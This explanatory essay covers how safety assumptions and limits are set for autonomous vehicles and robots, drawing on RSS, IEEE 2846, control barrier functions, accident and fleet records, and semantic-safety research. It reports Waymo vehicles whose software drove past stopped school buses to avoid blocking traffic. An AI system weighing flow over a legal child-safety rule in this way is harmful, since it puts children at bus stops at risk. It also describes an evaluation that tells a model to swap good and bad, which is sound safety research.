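To preserve permissiveness, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as dry flat roads or steep roads with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. The car must then infer which region it is in from evidence such as temperature and recent rain. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the car can be wrong about the region. Someone has to decide how likely ice must be before the car slows down, and therefore how many unnecessary delays are acceptable to avoid one skid.

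### The pedestrian who might jump into the road

The role of assumptions is especially clear with pedestrians, because almost any of them could step in front of a car. For a person standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that she might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. She would move half a meter, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. This model of her behavior makes the requirement less strict for the car by assuming that she will notice the danger and stop.

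On a fast road, RSS gives cars priority over a pedestrian on the sidewalk, so a car may assume that she will not suddenly run into the road. The car must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible if she steps out too late and it hits her. RSS also allows a car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out.

Koopman and colleagues discuss the same problem using the example of a child hidden among parked cars. They write that traffic would be gridlocked around the clock if a car treated every parked vehicle as certain to hide a child about to run out. They suggest adjusting the car's caution to the circumstances. The car would be less cautious in the middle of the night, when a child is unlikely to be there, and more cautious when children are nearby. It would slow to a crawl if a ball rolled into the street.

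If the car again takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 19 meters to stop from 50 kilometers per hour and 8.5 meters from 30. To stop for a child who appears 5 meters ahead, it could drive no faster than about 21 kilometers per hour. The mechanics gives a maximum speed for any chosen distance, but it doesn't determine how close a child the car should be able to stop for.

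IEEE's *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE 2846, 2022) addresses this kind of choice by defining a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in situations such as following a car or approaching a crosswalk. In slides introducing the draft, IEEE asked whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, or would rely on experience of what is "reasonably foreseeable". The draft defined this term as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

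For each situation, the assumptions are bounds on physical quantities, such as how fast a pedestrian may move, how sharply they may turn or how long they take to respond. In the slides, these bounds are symbols, much like the parameters of RSS. A companion review of 30 technical documents lists values that researchers had measured. For pedestrians, these include an average speed of 1.5 meters per second at crosswalks without signals, and maximum speeds of 4.6 and 12.4 meters per second for jaywalkers at intersections. The last figure is about Usain Bolt's top speed in his 100-meter world record.

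The car in the last example needs about 2.2 seconds to stop from 50 kilometers per hour. In that time, the average pedestrian covers 3.4 meters, the slower of the two jaywalkers covers 10, and the sprinter 28. A developer who assumed the sprinter's speed would have to make the car slow down for people standing well away from the road, while one who assumed the average speed would not account for people moving faster than that.

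The definition doesn't settle which value to use. Children run out between parked cars, and police forces count the resulting injuries, so the behavior has a measurable rate. Taken literally, the definition would count it as reasonably foreseeable on every street with parked cars. If a developer is to exclude it anywhere, someone must decide how rare a behavior has to be before it can be excluded.

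"Reasonably foreseeable" is therefore both a model of behavior and a norm. It describes how people usually move, a description that better data can improve, and it also determines what a driver is entitled to expect and who bears the risk when that expectation is wrong. Even if a survey found that pedestrians stepped out equally often on residential streets and on fast roads with sidewalks, RSS would still require cars to drive more cautiously on residential streets, because pedestrians have priority there.

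Traffic law has often already assigned priority, so engineers can copy its rules instead of making this judgment themselves. That is a good reason for them to follow the law closely, but it doesn't support the value-free reading, because the legislature then makes the value judgment. The law also leaves much open. It requires drivers to be careful, for example, without stating how fast they should assume a child might run.

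IEEE's slides said that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group behind the standard, more modestly states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios, and that errors of perception and prediction are outside its scope. The page lists a 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, as pending publication. The amendment's scope includes the same two reservations and still centers on a minimum set of reasonably foreseeable behaviors.

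A second document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), or IEEE 3321, helps developers choose the values. It describes ways to identify values for a particular situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate them against "different kinds of performance objectives of interest". This is useful because a developer has to justify each number. But the developer has to choose the objectives first. A company that mainly wants to prevent injuries to pedestrians could follow the same procedure as one that gives more weight to keeping traffic moving, and still assume a higher running speed.

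### Control barrier functions and the choice of a safe set

RSS applies to driving, but engineers have a more general way to prove that a machine stays within limits, called a control barrier function. They choose a function h that assigns a number to every state x of the machine. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. They then allow a command u only if

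ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and γ is a positive constant.

The inequality lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, as long as some available command always satisfies the inequality. A safety filter replaces any command that violates the inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it.

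Suppose engineers want to keep a robot at least half a meter from a person who is standing still. They can set h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in meters between the robot and the person. With γ equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 meters per second from 2 meters away and up to 0.1 meters per second from 0.6 meters away. If the engineers replace the half meter with 10 centimeters, the proof stays the same, but the robot may approach at up to 0.5 meters per second from 0.6 meters away.

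If the person can walk, d also changes when they move, so the engineers have to assume how fast they might go. If someone 2 meters away could approach at 1.6 meters per second, the inequality with the half-meter limit requires the robot to back away at 0.1 meters per second. If the person could run at 4 meters per second, the robot would have to back away at 2.5 meters per second. A robot with a wall behind it has no command that satisfies this requirement, so the guarantee no longer applies.

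The mathematics also doesn't require the "safe" set to be safe for anyone. If the engineers reversed the sign and set h = 0.5 − d, the same theorem would guarantee that the robot stayed within half a meter of the person, even if the person wanted to get away, as long as the robot could keep up.

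## What accident and fleet records show

Separation distances and braking rules protect people only while the assumptions behind them hold, and accident records show some of the cases where those assumptions failed. American records on industrial robots give the number of deaths and injuries but contain very little about how much time people spend near the machines. Robotaxi companies record the miles their vehicles drive, so researchers can calculate crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers.

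### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. He confirmed 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power, and 34 of the 41 involved robots fixed in place.

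At least 24 of the 41 victims died while someone was maintaining the robot. The records describe the maintenance in 17 of these cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne did not count how many victims were inside the guarded area. Ten descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain, but that doesn't establish where the victim was standing. Many of the descriptions are short, so the true numbers may be higher.

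In three deaths that investigators examined in detail, nobody had properly powered down the machine and locked it off. In 1984 the arm of a die-casting robot struck a worker who had entered its cell without shutting off the power. Another worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the molding machine started a new cycle. A third was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated.

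A fence protects people only if nobody is inside while the robot can move. Production workers seldom need to go in, but whoever clears a jam has to. Their safety then depends largely on someone remembering to cut the power and lock the switch, often while production is stopped. These deaths show that a limit can protect people well during normal operation but leave repair workers dependent on a procedure. The deaths are therefore poor evidence against speed or force limits.

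Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports employers sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. A sensor that reliably detects a person's torso may still miss an outstretched hand. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and for collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities.

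The largest American collection comes from Ohio's workers' compensation system. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, about 85 percent of which involved no more than a week off work. A force limit on the arm would have prevented few of the injuries from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts (a fifth of the claims), or from falls, slips and trips (a tenth).

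Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, a category that covers more than work with modern force-limited arms. It includes ordinary assembly, material handling and welding, and the claims start 15 years before ISO/TS 15066 set force limits for such arms.

### Why the counts are not rates

To compare the danger of two kinds of robot, researchers need to know how long people spend near each. Suppose one factory has 10 injuries in a million hours beside unfenced robots, and another has 5 injuries in 200,000 hours beside fenced ones. The second factory has half as many injuries, but its injury rate is two and a half times as high.

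None of the American studies has those hours. In Ohio, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved a robot with one. The lower count for caged robots doesn't show that cages are safer, because nobody knows how many people worked with each kind, and the descriptions in 590 other claims didn't make clear whether there was a cage. If two-thirds of the robots in those 590 claims had cages, caged robots would account for slightly more claims than uncaged ones.

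The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers. The deaths Layne counted stayed at seven to nine in each five-year period while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This may mean each robot became much safer, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of the hours American workers spent within reach of a robot.

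Accident counts from different countries are also hard to compare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, nearly five times as many as Sanders and colleagues found in the United States over a shorter period. The American reports cover only severe injuries, so the ratio is weak evidence of which country has safer robots. Keyword searches also return some irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker whose chest was crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another who died of natural causes.

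Some researchers use the number of robots per 1,000 workers as a rough measure of exposure. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. The figure covers all work injuries. Robots may reduce these by taking over heavy and dangerous jobs, even if their own safety limits are poorly chosen.

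### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far better exposure data. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark based on police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas, and counts every crash its vehicles were in, whoever was at fault. These are its figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

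| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95 percent. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and 3 serious ones where it predicts 58. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the reductions are roughly 79 to 85 percent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones. The second interval is wider because it depends on only three crashes. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare precisely, since drivers at the national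 average would cause three or four over this distance.

Earlier studies found similar reductions. In a paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than for recent cars with driver assistance. The second comparison partly answers the objection that robotaxis seem safer only because they are compared with old cars.

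Waymo raises the human benchmark to include injury crashes that police never hear about, an estimated 32 percent of the total. The adjustment is reasonable because robotaxi companies must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be large, at about 74 percent instead of 82.

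### How the driving area changes the result

Waymo's vehicles have nearly the same injury crash rate in San Francisco and Phoenix, but that rate is 90 percent below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71 percent below it in Phoenix. Most of the difference arises because the benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The city accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and more than half of the injury crashes expected at the human benchmark rates. Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73 percent. A company can therefore raise or lower its overall figure by changing its operational design domain, even if the software stays the same.

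Waymo corrects for some of this by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, and by leaving freeways out of the benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer for city streets, but it can't be applied to freeways or to a city with snow.

Waymo also compares its vehicles with the average for all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, but the standard in British law and the UN rules is a careful and competent driver. Even if such a driver had only 60 percent of the average injury rate, Waymo's rate, at 18 percent of the average, would easily meet that standard.

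The reductions also hold for the groups that might have faced more risk. Waymo reports 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes. Those with injuries fell by 48 percent and now make up nearly half of Waymo's total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that any type of crash that falls by less than the total becomes a larger share of the crashes that remain. So a large share of rear-end crashes does not mean that robotaxis have more of them per mile.

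These figures are strong evidence that a vehicle can be much safer than human drivers without knowing what the people around it want. But they cover only crashes, so they leave out cases such as a robotaxi driving past children leaving a school bus without hitting anyone.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, published its findings in 2019.

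The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 meters away and traveling at about 44 miles per hour. Braking at 7 meters per second squared, it could have stopped in about 28 meters. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

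The Uber crash involving Herzberg was a failure of perception, made worse by an assumption about how pedestrians behave. The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Better sensors alone would not have fixed this, because the software's designers had assumed that people follow the rule about where to cross.

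Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency maneuver, to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to warn the operator and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. These choices gave priority to smooth driving and relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software did not.

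The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and later sold its self-driving unit.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

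On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

The car pulled over to reach its minimal risk condition. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned, the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was designed to clear the lane after that kind of collision, and it carried out the maneuver much as intended.

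The perception error only partly explains the injury, because Cruise's engineers also had to decide what the car should do when it was unsure. After a car hits a person, it is usually safer for the car to stay put. But a car that stays put after every bump blocks traffic, and San Francisco's fire department was already complaining about robotaxis getting in its way. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change when they pull over and when they remain still. The decision is simpler for a robot arm that cuts its own power, since the arm rarely has to choose between two places to stop.

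California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month as the crash. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the state had determined that the vehicles could not safely operate without a human driver. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and later that year it admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

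Cruise's false report matters for fleet statistics in general because NHTSA's crash data, including the data behind Waymo's comparison, come from the companies themselves. Waymo points out that it must report any crash with an alleged injury and that NHTSA can act on inconsistencies. That gives Waymo a good reason to report accurately, but Cruise was under the same obligation when it filed its false report.

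### A child in Santa Monica, 2026

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarized in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and hurried across the road in front of it. The Waymo vehicle was traveling at 17 miles per hour. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

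Waymo said its vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 miles per hour before hitting her. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the model is right, the vehicle's quick reaction probably prevented a worse injury.

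However, the model compares only reactions. It gives the imaginary driver the same starting speed of 17 miles per hour, and the starting speed mattered a great deal here. Over a given distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. A car that slows from 17 to 6 could therefore have stopped in the same distance from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 miles per hour.

If the vehicle had been going just over one mile per hour slower and had begun braking at the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching the child. A human with slower reactions would have needed to be going slower still. But with other children, a crossing guard and a double-parked SUV nearby, a careful parent might well have been driving at 10 miles per hour.

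If Waymo's account is accurate, neither perception nor braking failed. The remaining question is what speed limit a vehicle should follow when passing stopped cars outside a school, where a child could be hidden behind any of them. The choice between 17 and 10 mph depends on how much delay is acceptable to avoid a rare collision.

NHTSA opened an investigation six days after the crash. It is examining how the vehicles are meant to behave around school zones, especially at drop-off and pickup times, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the vehicle did after the impact. These are the right questions, since Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver doesn't address them. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in March 2026.

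### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo vehicles driving past such buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The Austin district listed 19 violations in one letter. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the letter describes one vehicle driving past a bus before a student who had just walked in front of it reached the curb, though nobody was hurt.

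In most cases the vehicles slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that, according to Waymo's recall filing, the company had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. As a result, when a vehicle was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the vehicle as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

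Waymo's software let the rule against obstructing buses override the rule that a vehicle should stay behind a loading school bus. Both rules are sensible, but traffic law ranks the second higher because a child may step out unseen. Waymo noted that the sensors and the collision avoidance system kept working while its vehicles drove past. That is partly reassuring, but the law requires drivers to wait even when they see no child, so that nobody's safety depends on spotting one in time.

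Waymo said it had fixed the software by November 17, and in December it formally recalled just over 3,000 vehicles. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, saying that the highest safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better." Austin officials counted at least five violations after the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and by late January 2026 the totals had reached 23 in Austin and 9 in Atlanta.

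One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin was the first to stop for a school bus. Its software sent a worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly flagged the uncertainty, but Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to release the vehicle. Waymo could have required a second opinion or made the vehicle wait until the bus moved off, though either rule would have added some time to every stop.

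The NTSB found that six vehicles passed that bus, including five with human drivers who made the same mistake or didn't care. State officials who run school transportation estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Waymo says its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times each week and handle them better than people do. This may be true, but a comparison would need the rate of violations per stopped bus, and neither figure can be converted to that rate.

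### The request for a pause

In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students got on and off buses, until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Atlanta's schools made a similar request. In CBS News's *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), a spokesperson for the Austin district said the company "refused to cease operations" during those hours. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record.

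The district was asking for a narrower operational design domain. Few safety limits are technically simpler, because a vehicle needs only a clock and a map to follow this one. With that limit in place, children's safety would not have depended on the software recognizing a stop arm or on a remote worker's answer.

The argument for refusing the pause is serious. In Austin, Waymo has 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If average drivers had taken over the same trips, and both rates hold at those hours, there would have been two or three more injury crashes per million miles. The pause would also have shut down the service for about eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

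But the people who would have benefited from continued service are spread across the city, while the violations endangered children at bus stops, whose parents and schools had asked for the pause. Waymo could also have adopted a smaller restriction, such as keeping vehicles off streets with bus stops when buses use them. How much weight to give each group is a value judgment, and Waymo made it in practice by continuing to drive, using software that did not represent the district's objection.

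On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to formally review whether their recall had solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency has not concluded that the recall failed. The lack of citations suggests that Waymo may since have solved much of the problem, although those eight months include the summer vacation.

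### The effect of a single limit

Accident records are biased toward failures. Nobody files a report when a robot arm stops against someone's forearm at 140 newtons, or when a car waits behind a bus until a child has crossed. The four vehicle cases are in the record because something went wrong, so they show which assumptions can fail but not how often they do.

Fleet data include the uneventful miles, but they don't isolate the effect of any one factor. Waymo's 82 percent reduction reflects its sensors, driving software, remote staff and choice of streets, as well as any fixed limits on speed and distance. Those limits may account for most of the reduction or very little of it. To find out, Waymo would have to change one limit and keep everything else the same, for instance by lowering the top speed near schools in half of its cities.

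Even then, an answer would take a long time because injuries are so rare. Waymo's vehicles have had one crash with an injured pedestrian for every 39 million miles. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA cited in late 2025, the fleet would have one such crash every four to five months, and only some of them happen near schools. The company could instead count hard braking or near misses, which are far more common, but it would have to assume that fewer near misses mean fewer injured children.

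## Tests on robots that take open-ended instructions

A robotaxi always has the same job, so its designers know roughly which harms to guard against, whereas a general-purpose robot may have to clear a table and later bring a child a drink. Developers build general-purpose robots on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge collections of text, images and recorded movements. One common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a request in ordinary language into movements.

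Robots can't yet do everything people ask. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a whole humanoid, but Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that the developers had trained it specifically for every task in the launch video. Researchers have already begun to test safety limits for harms that depend on what the robot is carrying and where.

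### One motion, different harms

Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup of water across an empty office at 0.2 meters per second and passes over a laptop. The arm is slow, touches nobody and is not about to hit anything, so it complies with every force, speed and distance limit discussed so far. But a jolt could spill the water and ruin the laptop, which would not happen if the arm carried a dry sponge along the same path.

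The ruined laptop would not count as harm under ISO 12100, which covers only harm to people. But a gentle action can also hurt a person, for example if a robot serves peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for the many common-sense constraints that rule out such actions and are hard to list exhaustively. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes action safety (staying within physical limits), decision safety (choosing actions that suit the context) and human-centered safety (behaving in line with people's intentions, norms and expectations).

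### A language model that proposes the limits

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for the cup and the laptop. It works in four steps:

1. Software combines 50 to 200 camera images into a three-dimensional map and labels the objects in it.
2. A program asks the language model GPT-4o about each object. It asks whether the held item would be unsafe above, under or around that object, or in one of nine other spatial relationships. It also asks whether the arm should be cautious nearby and whether it may tilt the item.
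3. The program turns the answers into geometry. For a cup of water and a laptop, it fits a smooth shape around the laptop and extends it upward beyond the robot's reach.
4. A safety filter based on control barrier functions keeps the gripper out of that shape.

Nobody on the team wrote a rule about cups and laptops, so the values in this system come mostly from GPT-4o, a model trained on human text. The filter also enforces limits on collisions, joint angles and joint speeds regardless of GPT-4o's output, but it does not limit contact force.

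The team drove a real arm by remote control through three scenes, with five runs for each combination of scene and object. The table gives the average share of time in which the arm broke at least one limit, for some of these combinations:

| Scene | Object held | No filter | Geometric limits only | Semantic limits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
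| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that physical limits miss some violations. With the same books, the geometric filter prevented every violation involving the sponge but very few involving the water.

The team counted only violations of the limits that GPT-4o had proposed, so the arm could have caused a hazard the model overlooked without changing the zeros in the last column. In a separate test on more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99 percent of those on the researchers' list, but only 60 percent of the constraints it proposed were on the list. The other 40 percent would restrict the robot for no reason the researchers recognized. The researchers had also adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation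 data, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The researchers still made some of the value judgments. GPT-4o selects only "caution" or "no caution", and they decided how much caution slows the arm. In one demonstration, the arm could approach the edge of a forbidden region only a quarter as fast under "caution". They also made the rule against tilting a cup a penalty instead of a strict limit, so that the filter would be less likely to run out of permitted commands. The guarantee therefore covers where the cup goes but not whether it stays upright.

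The semantic limits did not slow people down in a small test of moving bottles. Operators completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent violating the limits fell from 5 percent to zero. But only the robot moved objects in the scenes, so the experiments don't show how well the filter would work if someone slid a laptop under the cup.

*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) criticizes relying on predefined spatial relationships, because they ignore how the layout of a scene affects the way a risk spreads. For instance, a shelf above the laptop would catch the water, but the forbidden region still extends straight up through the shelf. The paper also describes a method that estimates risk partly from videos of people. Such a method takes its values from what people do, which may include bad habits.

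### Learning from images of a spill

A list of spatial relationships is little help in handling an open bag of candy, because whether the candy spills depends on how the robot grips and lifts the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm learn what causes spills from examples. They recorded 1,300 attempts to handle a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which the arm lifted the bag and spilled some, and labeled by hand the images that showed a spill.

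The filter has to act before anything falls out, so it uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each command. It gives each state s a safety value

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here ℓ(s) is negative if the state looks like a spill, and f(s, a) is the state that the world model predicts after command a. V(s) is the lowest value of ℓ in the best future the robot can still choose. Suppose nothing has spilled and ℓ is 0.4, but even the best command leads to a state with a value of −0.2. Then V is −0.2, and a spill is unavoidable. The filter takes over earlier, when a proposed command would lower V to 0.3 or less.

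To test the filter, the team deliberately trained a bad controller. They sealed the bag's opening from the inside and demonstrated lifting the bag by its closed end, so the controller learned a grip that spills candy from an open bag. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, which is consistent with a drop from 11 runs to 4 out of 15 in each condition. In all but one of the remaining failures, the arm spilled less than 5 percent of the candy. The filter also did not interfere with a good controller, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

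In a simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. With the filter, it knocked one over in 20 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent without it, and completed the task safely more often. A rival method knocked one over in 22 percent of runs but left 70 percent of the tasks unfinished.

A failure rate of one in four or five would be unacceptable for a force limit. The inductive argument behind safety filters is sound, but here both the predictions and the definition of failure are learned approximations. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the training data. When they trained a filter for a simulated car on data without right turns, it treated states as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right. That error made the filter too cautious, but a filter trained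 on spilled candy might not recognize spilled bleach.

The value judgments in this system come from the people who labeled the images. The team counted a run as a failure if even one Skittle fell out, which is stricter than most people would be at home. The team suggests that a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, could label the images in future. The judgment would then come from a model trained on human text, as in the cup experiment. The switch between task and fallback depends only on the learned value, so any force and speed limits would have to come from the arm's own controller.

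### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to write the rules in ordinary language. A robot constitution is a list of rules that developers put before each request to a model. One such rule is "I should pass objects to humans safely and respectfully." The team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write most of the rules. They gave it images of homes and offices to which another model had added hazards, and it generated a rule to prevent each accident. It then revised the rules by generating situations in which following them would have bad results. For example, Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being would forbid surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimize harm.

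To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from altered images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. In one item, a recycling robot is told to ignore a young child who is watching it and crush the trash. The model judges whether the instruction is undesirable or, if given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the share of answers that match people's votes. The team measured desirability because it includes people's preferences as well as injuries, and acknowledged that it varies between individuals.

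They also tried to separate the contribution of the rules from that of the model. In a second version of the test, they told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
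| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the ordinary test, the constitutions helped only a little, because Gemini already knew most of what people find undesirable. Even the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent, which the team said may reflect the underlying model more than the rule. In the swapped test, the long constitutions did much better than the short ones. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" requires no idea of goodness, so a model can apply it correctly even with its values reversed. (The model without a constitution was at a disadvantage here, because its question asked directly for a value judgment.)

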